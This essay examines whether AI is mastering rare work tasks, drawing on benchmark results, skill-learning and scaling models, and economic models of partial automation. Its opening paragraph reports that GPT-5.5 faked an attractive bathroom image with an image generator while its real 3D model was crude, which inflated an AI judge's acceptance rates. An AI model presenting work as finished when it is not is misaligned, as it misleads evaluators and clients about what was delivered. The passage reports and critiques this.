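Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center tried an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match the human results for earlier models and then used it on two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the model in the right program to notice this, which is something agents are still bad at. An AI judge could therefore make the tail seem to shrink faster than it does, because newer models are better at producing work that looks finished.

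The Center also found that agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer, so it doesn't use time horizons for the index. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, reports and looking up data. Welingelichte Kringen reports that agents have the most trouble with jobs in which many files must fit together, such as a house that has to look right from every side.

The same article quotes the Center as saying that the score doubles every three months. The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, which is about four doublings, but it can double only once more without passing 100%. The failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7% over the same period, and at that pace it would halve about every 17 months. Completing 41% of these projects also doesn't mean that agents can do 41% of remote work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)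 reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's output with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. The public part of the benchmark has 220 tasks, five per occupation.

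When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, with 47.6% wins and ties. If the 220 tasks were a random sample of such work, the 95% interval would be about 41% to 54%. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

At launch, the best model depended on the format of the output. GPT-5 did better on plain text, while Claude Opus 4.1 did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, where layout matters. The overall ranking could therefore mislead a firm that mostly needs spreadsheets.

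The main weakness is that a win or a tie only compares the model's product with a human expert's, so 83% doesn't mean that 83% of the products were correct. A second expert of equal skill would get about 50% if there were no ties, and somewhat more with ties. A model that scores above 50% can be better than the average professional at pleasing the judges and still make serious mistakes in some of the products the judges prefer. The tasks also come with clear instructions and the necessary files, while in a real job, working out what the client wants can take much of the time.

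OpenAI offers an automated grader for people who can't pay experts, but doesn't treat it as a full substitute. The Center for AI Safety notes that the grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another. Scores from an automated grader shouldn't be added to the series of expert scores as if they were the same measurement.

### What "solved" and "tail" mean in each

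None of these five measures defines a tail of tasks that people seldom need, so the third column of the table gives the nearest equivalent.

| Series | What counts as solved | Nearest thing to a tail | Weight of each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | An automatic score at the level of a skilled person, in half the attempts | Tasks longer than the agent's horizon | Less for each task in a large family of similar ones |
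| BRIDGE | A predicted 50% chance of passing | Tasks more difficult than the model can handle, converted to human hours | None: it estimates each task's difficulty separately |
| MIT's survey | An answer that a worker thinks a manager would accept without edits | Long tasks, though they are only slightly harder | Equal for each rated answer |
| Remote Labor Index | A product at least as good as the paid freelancer's | Projects that agents still fail, often with many linked files | Equal for each project, with a separate total in dollars |
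| GDPval | A product that experts prefer to a professional's or consider as good | Tasks on which the professional still wins | Equal for each task, with the same number per occupation |

Different definitions of "solved" explain part of the gap between the autumn 2025 results of 70%, 47.6% and 2.5%. In the MIT survey, requiring an answer better than an average worker's, rather than a minimally sufficient one, cuts the success rate from 60% to 27%. This is a large drop, but 27% is still far above 2.5%.

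Task length explains very little of the difference in success rates between the MIT survey and the Remote Labor Index. The median task takes a person 2.75 hours in the MIT survey and 11.5 hours in the Remote Labor Index. On MIT's curve of success against task length, that difference would lower success by about four percentage points.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from what the agent has to deliver. In the MIT survey, a model writes a few hundred words. For GDPval it produces documents, spreadsheets and slides, and for the Remote Labor Index it may have to make a film or a 3D model in professional software. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. Such file problems can hardly occur when a model only has to write a text answer.

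The series also cover different periods. The newest models in the MIT survey date from August 2025, two months before the Remote Labor Index began. The best score on the index rose by 3.3 in log-odds in just over a year, about eight times the yearly gain in the MIT survey. Newer models, better tools and bigger budgets may all have contributed, but no study has measured how much by running the same models on both sets of tasks.

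None of the headline figures weights tasks by how rare they are in use. The Remote Labor Index counts a freelance job that thousands of clients request each week the same as one that a single client has ever wanted. METR's adjustment for large families only stops groups of similar test tasks from dominating the result. A rise in any of these figures could therefore come from common tasks, rare ones or both. The MIT team is closest to being able to tell which, because it asked workers how often each task comes up in their job. It could use those answers to publish separate success rates for frequent and infrequent tasks and show whether the gap is closing.

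## Modelling how the tail shrinks and projecting it

None of the published measurements separates results for common and rare tasks, so projecting how fast the tail will shrink requires a model of how AI systems learn to do rarer tasks. One model describes how a language model learns skills during training, and another describes how missing skills limit the length of the jobs an agent can finish. Together they imply how fast the unsolved share should fall, which can be checked against the MIT survey.

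### Common skills first

When developers train larger language models on more text, the average prediction error falls smoothly, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains both by suggesting that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta. Each quantum is a fact, a rule or a small procedure that a model has either learned or not.

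The derivation starts by ranking these skills from most to least often needed for predicting text. The frequencies are assumed to follow Zipf's law with an exponent s = 1 + a, where a is positive, so the skill at rank k helps with this share of predictions:

p(k) = c × k^−(1+a)

The constant c makes the shares add up to 100%. A common skill reduces the average error more than a rare one, so the model learns the skills in order of rank. Once it has learned the first n, the weight of everything it still lacks is the sum of the remaining shares. That sum is close to the area under the curve beyond n:

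unlearned weight ≈ c × ∫ k^−(1+a) dk, from n to infinity = (c ÷ a) × n^−a

If every skill improves the predictions that need it by the same amount, the gap between the average error and its minimum also shrinks in proportion to n^−a. Each skill appears suddenly, but the average looks smooth because it combines so many small jumps.

Two more assumptions connect the number of skills a model learns to its size and training data. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a model twice as large can hold twice as many skills. If a model needs at least τ examples of a skill to learn it, the last skill n it learns from D examples satisfies D × p(n) = τ. The data needed to learn the first n skills therefore grows in proportion to n^(1+a).

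When a is 0.5, halving the unlearned weight takes four times as many skills (4^−0.5 = 1/2) and eight times as much data (4^1.5 = 8).

| Skills learned | Weight still unlearned | Data needed, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% | 1 |
| 400 | 3.8% | 8 times |
| 1,600 | 1.9% | 64 times |
| 6,400 | 1.0% | 512 times |

The extra data has to contain new examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the model to training that repeats the same text several times, and it assumes that repetition creates no new rare skills. Under that assumption, a larger language model has the capacity to learn rarer skills but lacks the examples to learn them from.

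Skills may also differ in how many examples they require. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) restates the model so that a skill becomes learnable once the amount of data exceeds the relevant data the skill requires divided by the skill's frequency. A skill that comes up once in 1,000 tokens and takes a million relevant tokens to learn would need a billion tokens of text. A skill ten times rarer that takes only 1,000 relevant tokens would need 10 million, so it would become learnable first.

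### What the experiments support

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data built to have the right structure. They gave small neural networks 500 puzzles. Each input named a puzzle and contained 100 random bits, and the answer was whether three particular bits added up to an odd or an even number. Each puzzle used a different set of three bits, which the network had to discover from examples. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4.

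The networks made little progress on each puzzle for a while and then learned it suddenly, but the average error fell smoothly. They learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, starting with the most common. A puzzle ten times rarer was expected to take ten times as much training, but took only about 6.5 times as much.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the errors of seven public models from the Pythia series on about 10 million tokens of text. For the six smallest, the average error fell with size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model didn't fit this trend. On most individual tokens, the error fell across several model sizes rather than at a single size. The researchers suggest this is because most predictions draw on several skills, but they acknowledge that learning might be gradual, which would be a simpler explanation.

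Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the skills directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters mattered for each prediction. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they count this as rough agreement. On the puzzles, where the true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1.

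An error of that size makes the model almost useless for projecting the tail. If the slope is −1.24, a is 0.24 and halving the unlearned weight takes 18 times as many skills. If a is 0.083, it takes about 4,200 times as many.

The assumption that skills are independent is also doubtful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the model for leaving out how skills build on one another, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them. This dependence could speed up or slow down progress in the tail. A model that has learned common skills may need little more to perform a rare skill made from them, as when GPT-5.4 used Python to produce Brainfuck, but if one of the parts is rare, the model has to learn that part first.

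### Falling dominoes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, give a different explanation of why rare skills take longer to learn. They trained a network on two parity puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare puzzle only after it had finished learning the common one. The rare puzzle took about twice as long in total as the common one, rather than ten times as long. The researchers call this the Domino effect.

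They propose that the cause is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters during training. In the simplest kind, the size of each adjustment depends on the strength of the training signal, so a skill that comes up a tenth as often takes ten times as long to learn. Developers usually use optimisers that rescale the adjustments. In an extreme version, every parameter moves by the same amount, and only the direction depends on the signal. A common skill determines nearly all the directions until the network has learned it. After that, the weak signal from the rare skill determines them, and the network learns the rare skill at full speed.

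If skills are learned strictly one after another in this way, the time needed to learn n skills is proportional to n. With a = 0.5, halving the unlearned weight then takes four times as much training, compared with eight times if the time to learn a skill depends on its frequency. Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-puzzle experiment with several optimiser settings, and the results with the best of them fell between the two predictions.

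They also point to a reanalysis of DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which found exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.37 for the amount of training. The Domino account implies equal exponents, so these similar values give it some support. An exponent of 0.34 would mean that halving the reducible error takes about eight times as many parameters, far fewer than the Pythia exponent implies.

The Domino account is about training time. Models still need examples, and a model can't learn a company's refund rules with any optimiser if the rules aren't in the data.

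### From missing skills to time horizons

To get from skills to jobs, the subtask model uses the product rule. Let q be the subtask failure rate. An agent completes a job of n subtasks with probability (1 − q)^n, so its 50% horizon, counted in subtasks, is

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − q) ≈ 0.69 ÷ q

The horizon is about 34 subtasks at a failure rate of 2%, 69 at 1% and 138 at 0.5%, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord's half-life model uses the same rule, with minutes of human time in place of subtasks.

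A 2026 post on LessWrong interprets an agent's failure rate as mainly the share of subtasks in a field that the agent can't do yet. It treats the time a person takes on a job as a rough count of the job's separate challenges, which come from a large pool of these subtasks. On this reading, an agent with a 34-subtask horizon has mastered 98% of the subtasks that jobs in its field call for, weighted by how often each comes up, and the remaining 2% is its tail. The tail halves each time the horizon doubles.

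One commenter asked how to tell missing skills from random slips, since both produce the same curve. Repeated runs can separate the two, as they do for the split agent and the even agent. The post also allows for borderline subtasks that an agent completes only sometimes.

If the unlearned weight in the skill model is the failure rate in the subtask model, the horizon grows in proportion to n^a. With a = 0.5, doubling the horizon takes four times the skills and eight times the data. The post derives a similar law more simply. Horizons and the amount of training data have both grown exponentially, so one must be a power of the other. The post tentatively attributes the improvement to relevant examples but describes the mechanism as uncertain.

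That law implies a slowdown if the inputs grow more slowly. The post suggests that computing power for practice on checkable tasks is growing perhaps tenfold a year, and that this rate could soon drop to fourfold and later to about 1.5-fold. If tenfold growth corresponds to a horizon that doubles every 207 days, as in METR's long-run trend, the doubling time would be 344 days at fourfold growth and 3.2 years at 1.5-fold growth. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how horizons depend on data.

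### A prediction that fails

If the horizon doubles every 207 days because the tail is halving, other measures of the tail should halve about as fast. But in the MIT survey, the failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

The survey's rate is for failed tasks and the model's is for failed subtasks, but the model can still be used to predict the survey's results. The best AI models succeeded on 60% of hour-and-a-half tasks in spring 2024. Over the next 15 months, a subtask failure rate that halved every 207 days would have fallen to 22% of its starting value. Success on the same tasks would then have risen to 0.6^0.22, or about 90%, but the survey found just over 70%.

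Differences in subject matter can't explain much of the gap between the two sets of tasks. METR's tasks are mostly software, where practice material is plentiful, but Mertens and colleagues found that computer and mathematical tasks had a success rate of 55.6%, below the overall average. They also found that newer models improved by broadly similar amounts across most kinds of occupation. Workers wrongly rejecting good answers might explain some of the gap.

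Failures may also come in clusters. The product rule assumes that each subtask adds an independent risk of failure, but 34 subtasks that all depend on the same skill carry only one risk. In the extreme case where each job needs only one skill, an agent with a 2% failure rate would complete 98% of jobs of any length. When success hardly depends on length, a small drop in the failure rate could lengthen the horizon enormously, so we could infer very little about the size of the tail from a longer horizon.

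Another possibility is a falling risk of failure, as in the Weibull curve:

chance of success = e^−(t/λ)^k

Here t is the task's length, λ sets the time scale, and k sets how the risk of failure changes during the task. When k is 1, the risk is constant and the curve reduces to the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and falls as the task goes on.

Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with this curve. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. They changed little as models improved over the years, so the progress came from λ. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

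When k is 0.6, doubling the horizon divides the accumulated risk on a task by only 1.5. The predicted success rate in the MIT survey drops from 90% to 82%, which closes just under half of the gap.

The choice of curve matters even more for projecting when agents will meet a strict bar. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a logistic curve, which Hamilton found to fit slightly better than the Weibull. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizon is one twentieth of the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

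The rest of the gap probably comes from difficulty that doesn't grow with task length. A Weibull curve through MIT's success rates for ten-minute and 40-hour tasks would need a k of about 0.09, which would put nearly all the risk of failure at the very start of a task. The survey's short answers may explain this, since a model that understood the task had little left to get wrong. Mertens and colleagues show that, under one set of assumptions, the slope of their curve reflects how many steps in a task depend on earlier ones. Their shallow slope would then mean their tasks contain few such steps.

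Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the combined model. Under that model, learning more subtasks should raise the log-odds of success most on long tasks, because a missing skill can matter at more points. But in the survey, models with more than 100 billion parameters had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine subtasks, in which case an agent could know every subtask in a job and still fail the job.

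A horizon that doubles every seven months is therefore poor evidence that the unsolved share of work halves every seven months. The combined model may hold for long chains of dependent steps in software, but it has already failed for short written tasks, which make up much of what people ask of AI.

### When developers choose the practice

The order in which models learn skills is also a problem, because developers no longer rely only on text that people happen to have written. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A computer can generate and check huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems, so a model can practise skills that hardly anyone needs. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives this as one reason clear specifications still matter for automation.

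Agents may therefore master rare skills that can be checked automatically before common skills that can't. For example, they could learn to sort numbers in Brainfuck before they learn to settle a dispute between two customers. The formula n^−a would then no longer describe how much work remains, because it assumes that agents master the most common skills first.

Suppose 30% of work depends on skills that nobody can check automatically, and that these skills don't improve. The other 70% follows the table for a = 0.5. Going from 100 learned skills to 6,400 would lower the unsolved share of all work only from 35% to 31%. A list of the newly learned skills would look impressive, but most people would notice little change in their work.

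The reply is that practice changes how often each skill comes up in training, but that frequency is still what matters, whether the examples come from the web or from exercises. AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, provides some support for this. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) found that the frequencies of the positions it meets follow Zipf's law. In Connect Four, AlphaZero judged the most common positions most accurately, even though these are early positions and the hardest to evaluate, since so many games can follow from them. Its error rose gradually as positions became rarer, without the sharp step that the quantization model implies, probably because board positions aren't separate skills.

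I find no flaw in this reply as a claim about learning, but it gives up the link between learning and usefulness.

 

To project the tail from it, we would need to know which skills developers have agents practise and how that mix compares with the work people need done. Developers seldom publish this.

Neumann and Gros also found that in Oware and Checkers, agents above a certain size played worse than smaller ones. Late positions come up unusually often in training on these games, although they matter less to the result. The larger agents judged late positions more accurately than the smaller ones did, but the more important early positions less accurately. Neumann and Gros suggest that the larger agents had shifted their capacity to the frequent positions. A language model that practises mostly on checkable exercises might have a milder form of the same problem.

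### Whether the rest will yield

People who accept that AI has mastered many common tasks still disagree about the rest. Mertens and colleagues expect steady gains across most text-based work, and estimate that models could do such tasks almost perfectly, at the level of an average worker, by 2035. They call this estimate aggressive, and it covers only what models can do when given all the necessary information, which companies may find difficult or expensive to arrange.

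The LessWrong post predicts that progress will come field by field, at a pace set by data. On this view, practice in software and mathematics very likely won't transfer much to medical discovery or dealing with people, so those fields will need their own examples. Some of these are easy to collect, while others take a long time. The MIT survey is some evidence against this view, since models improved at similar rates in most occupations. But its tasks didn't involve using files or software, where a lack of examples might matter more.

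In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. He estimates that remote workers worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year. If the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia kept growing at its past rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil expects growth to slow by around 30% with each doubling, as it has in other young industries, which lengthens the wait to decades. He still gives a 30% chance that it will take ten years or less.

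Erdil also expects the remaining tasks to be more expensive for agents to do. Evolution has had a very long time to make human brains efficient at seeing, moving and coping with a changing situation, but almost none to make them efficient at arithmetic. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation. In early 2025, he put their speed advantage at less than tenfold for research that takes an agent many steps. If this pattern continues, agents may become able to do some of the rarest work long before they can do it cheaply.

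The essay appeared in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter whose posts give their authors' views, not necessarily Epoch's. The podcast *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* shows that Epoch's researchers disagreed with each other at the time.

Erdil doesn't think the tail will stay unsolved forever, but he warns against projecting it from what AI can do today. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of AI's important abilities that included neither programming nor answering questions. Erdil argues that extrapolating trends works reasonably well for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. He expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has plenty of data and evolution has given people no special advantage. AI would then reach human level at scientific reasoning before many everyday tasks that depend on perception and movement,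 however common those tasks are.

Forecasters with shorter timelines expect AI to speed up its own development. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes earlier forecasts that divided AI research into many tasks and modelled how automating some of them would lead to the rest being automated sooner. If that happens, progress will be faster than past rates suggest. Erdil objects that research is as messy as other remote work and that experiments need computing power as well as ideas. He puts the chance of a tenfold speed-up from software alone within a decade at about 10%. According to the LessWrong post, faster research also wouldn't by itself supply examples from hospitals or factories.

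| Expectation | What should happen to the tail | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gains across text-based work | Failure rates fall at a similar pace for common and rare tasks | Some occupations stop improving while others continue |
| Progress field by field, limited by data | Quick gains where practice is cheap, slow gains elsewhere | Large gains in a field without much new training data |
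| Decades until AI can do all remote work | Long, visual and changeable work comes last and costs the most | Agents do such work cheaply and reliably within a few years |
| Automated research speeds up the rest | Failure rates fall faster once AI does most AI research | AI does most AI research, but other fields improve no faster |

The Remote Labor Index is the most relevant recent evidence on long, visual work. Its best completion rate has risen steeply, which is hard to reconcile with a slow start on such jobs. But none of its projects requires talking to the client, so the result is weaker evidence about work in which the situation changes along the way. Agents also had larger budgets by the end, which matters because Erdil's argument is partly about cost. A better test would track both the completion rate and the price of a completed project, separately for commonly and rarely requested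 kinds of work.

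## Working out what solving rarer tasks is worth

The price of a completed job matters because an agent that can do more kinds of task isn't necessarily worth much more to its users. Solving a new kind of task adds value only if it reduces the work people still have to do or gives them something they couldn't get before.

### A driver for one trip in a hundred

John Wentworth argued in 2020 that most of the value of automation often lies in the rarest cases. His main example is a car that drives itself safely on 99 trips out of 100 and needs a person to prevent an accident on the remaining one. Nobody knows which trip that will be, so someone has to sit behind the wheel every time. Wentworth guesses that such a car has less than 10% of the value of one that needs no driver, and maybe less than 1%. Cruise control and emergency braking are useful, but a car that needs no driver would free up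 the roughly one hour American workers spend commuting each weekday.

The startup wanted to automate mortgage approvals. Each approval depends on a list of conditions, such as proof of income or an appraisal of the house. About 90% of these conditions, weighted by frequency, were fairly easy to automate. But most files contained something unusual, so a person still had to work on most loans, and the company couldn't offer real answers on the spot.

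The product rule gives a similar result. If a file has 20 conditions and the software handles 90% of them, with the exceptions scattered at random, it can finish only 12% of files without a person. How much work the software saves on the rest depends on what the person has to do. The table is based on a person taking three minutes per condition, which is an hour for a whole file.

| Conditions the software handles | Files that need no person | Time saved if the person does only the exceptions | Time saved if the person must first read the file for 30 minutes |
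|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 90% | 46% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% | 63% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.9% | 99% |

If the person has to redo every unusual file from the start, the time saved equals the share of files in the second column. Even then, most of the gain comes before the software reaches 100%. Going from 90% to 99% adds 70 percentage points to the time saved, and going from 99% to 100% adds 18.

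Most of the value is in the tail only if the unusual cases need a person and having one person oversee many jobs at once doesn't help much. Wentworth thinks the second condition is more often the limiting one. Sharing a person across jobs can fail to help because they would react too slowly, as in the car or when a customer expects an instant answer, or because they need the whole context to deal with any part of a job. In some mortgage files, for example, one document is acceptable only if another is present and a third is missing, so the person has to work through most of the file.

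### How low the failure rate has to be

In a follow-up, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth argues that engineers can't get this value by fixing problems as they come up. If a system has 100 parts and any six can interact to cause a new kind of failure, he counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where problems can occur. This counts each group of six parts once for every possible order. There are about 1.2 billion distinct groups, which is still far too many to fix one at a time.

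One commenter objected that a huge number of possible failures doesn't make any of them likely. Another pointed out that the big technology companies write buggy software, fix problems as they appear, and still create a lot of value. The second commenter proposed that each field has a rough threshold of reliability, below which few people will use a product. In a made-up example, a product with a failure rate of 0.1% reaches 1% of its market, one with a rate of 0.01% reaches half, and one with a rate of 0.001% reaches 99%. Wentworth agreed and said that the commenter had expressed the idea better than he had.

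On this account, a steep rise in value can still take years. The example requires the failure rate to fall a hundredfold, which would take almost four years if the rate halved every 207 days, the pace at which METR's time horizon has doubled.

### Paying for another attempt or for a person

The forum reply that makes the claim about shrinking tails starts from a different choice, in which a company can hand tasks to people instead of waiting for an agent that never fails. The company can pay for more attempts or hand over more of the tasks, in whatever mix is cheapest.

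Take a task that costs $50 when a person does it and $7 each time an agent attempts it, including the cost of checking the result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, so

expected cost = $7 ÷ p

This is less than $50 when p is above 7 ÷ 50, or 14%.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected cost with the agent | Saving compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
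| 14% | $50.00 | $0 |
| 25% | $28.00 | $22.00 |
| 50% | $14.00 | $36.00 |
| 90% | $7.78 | $42.22 |
| 100% | $7.00 | $43.00 |

An agent that fails three out of four attempts still saves $22 per task. The saving grows smoothly from the break-even point, and raising reliability from 90% to 100% adds only 78 cents. If most work were like this, the benefits of AI would arrive gradually, as agents passed the break-even point on one kind of task after another.

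The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. With a split agent, which always completes half its tasks and always fails the other half, the best policy is to try once and then call a person if the attempt fails. This costs an average of $7 + 0.5 × $50 = $32 per task, instead of $14.

A company that doesn't know how often its agent succeeds at a task has to estimate this from the agent's failures. If every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failures in a row is 1 ÷ (n + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. After five failures the chance is 14.3%, just enough to justify a sixth attempt. After six it is 12.5%, and the company has spent $42 on the agent, so it should hand the task over.

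The calculation also assumes a reliable check. If the check misses one bad result in ten, and each miss costs $500 to fix later, an agent with a 50% success rate costs $58 per task on average, which is more than the person does. The break-even success rate rises from 14% to about 55%, assuming the person makes no mistakes.

Some attempts do harm before anyone can check them. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes how, on August 1, 2012, someone at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, accidentally connected the real market to a program that generated random test orders. The firm fixed the problem about 45 minutes later but did not survive the mistake. An agent in the example above saves at most $43 per task, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million on each task, an average loss of $50, would more than cancel the benefit.

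### When a person can take over

Whether handing a job over to a person works depends first on how long the job can wait. Suppose one person looks after 20 jobs that each need attention 1% of the time, at random moments. Two or more will need it at once about 1.7% of the time. The resulting delay hardly matters for insurance forms, but it could be fatal for cars in traffic. Better engineering can sometimes remove the time pressure. A car that can pull over safely when it meets something strange needs someone on call instead of behind the wheel, so it can be valuable before it can handle every surprise.

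The person also needs enough context. An agent can shorten the half hour of reading in the mortgage example by listing what it has checked and what is still missing. But some context isn't in the file. Research on human loan officers, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that working with a local officer instead of a remote one raised approvals by 0.64 percentage points for home purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing. The additional loans were no riskier than those the lenders already approved. This suggests that local knowledge has some value even in a standardised business, but changes only a few decisions.

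Checking can cost more than the work itself. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer for the organisation's newsletter asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the text still had so many small errors that the writer preferred to start from scratch. Opus 4.5 is now several versions old, but checking doesn't necessarily get cheaper as models improve, because the remaining errors may be harder to find. If checking a $50 article costs $48 and an attempt costs $2, an agent that always succeeds would still only break even.

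A bug fix with a good test suite is nearly the opposite case. It can usually wait, the tests cost almost nothing to run, and an engineer can take over if the agent gets stuck. The delegation argument applies well to such work, while Wentworth's applies to work in which the handover itself is slow, dangerous or expensive.

### Tasks too rare to automate one at a time

The forum reply also expresses doubt that many tasks that come up only once in 100 or 1,000 hours are worth fully automating. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so a $50 task that comes up every 1,000 hours costs $100 per employee per year. A firm with 20 such employees could save at most $2,000 a year by automating it, which wouldn't pay for much engineering. But if a general model learned the task as part of a wider improvement and a million people had the same need, the saving could reach $100 million a year.

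Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, expects this difference to shape automation in biology labs. He predicts that labs will automate their high-volume tests one by one. Most other lab tasks are too varied for that, so he expects them to wait until machines can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing and electrical repairs.

Until then, people do the remaining tasks. Kitchen Soap's *A Mature Role for Automation* (2013) divides these into simple jobs that are too infrequent or expensive to automate, such as sweeping the floor, and jobs too complex, rare or irregular for designers to analyse or even imagine. The tasks that agents hand over are likely to be harder than average, so the break-even calculation may use too low a price for a person's work. If a person cost $100 per task instead of $50, an agent would need to succeed only 7% of the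 time to be worth trying first.

### Weak links

Economists have built formal models of the same problem for jobs, firms and whole economies. Many start from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, which multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together, so one task done badly spoils the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most but not all of the steps of a recipe. The model is named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger, which became brittle in the cold and leaked, destroying the shuttle in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

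*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) uses a strict version of this idea to score how far AI can automate a task. If AI can fully do four of a task's five steps and none of the fifth, its average score across the steps is 0.8, but the paper scores the task 0 because a person has to stay involved. This is appropriate for Wentworth's car, but if a person can finish an agent's report in ten minutes, it treats an agent that did four fifths of the work as if it had done nothing.

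Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker relieved of one task can spend the time on the others. For example, a worker might divide the day equally among three tasks, with the quality of each equal to the share of the day spent on it. Output is the product of the three qualities, 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.037. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of only 0.2, below the worker's 0.33, the worker can spend half the day on each of the other two, and output rises to 0.2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.05. Partial automation can thus be worthwhile even when the machine is worse than the person, and Gans and Goldfarb find that it can raise the worker's income. They also find that a firm may need to automate several tasks together for any of the automation to be profitable, even if the machines improve smoothly.

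The order of tasks also matters. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out neighbouring steps as an unbroken chain. Chains are valuable because they avoid handovers between agent and person. For example, a job might have five steps of ten minutes each, with every handover taking another five minutes.

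| Steps the agent does | Handovers | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 and 5 | 4 | 10 minutes |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 2 | 30 minutes |
| All five | 0 | 50 minutes |

An agent that learns to do step 2 saves 20 minutes, even though the step takes a person only 10. The value of solving a rare task therefore depends partly on whether agents can already do the work that comes before and after it.

For a whole economy, the result depends on how well more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, extra work on one task can't replace any of another. Suppose all tasks are equally important and machines do a share *a* of them in unlimited amounts at no cost. If σ is below 1 and people carry on with the remaining tasks as before, output is multiplied by

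(1 − a)^(−σ ÷ (1 − σ))

If the people whose tasks disappeared move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, output is multiplied by a further 1 ÷ (1 − a). The next table uses a σ of 0.25.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Output if people stay in their tasks | Output if people move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 85% | 1.9 times | 13 times |
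| 95% | 2.7 times | 54 times |
| 99% | 4.6 times | 464 times |

Within each column, halving the remaining share multiplies output by the same factor each time, so the largest absolute gains come last. The difference between the columns shows that weak links limit output much less when people can move to them. The table unrealistically assumes free, unlimited machines, so it illustrates the mechanism and doesn't forecast growth.

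*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies a related model to US history and finds that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. At that rate, a machine's advantage doubles in about 23 years, so a break-even calculation based on today's costs misses much of the long-run value of automating a task.

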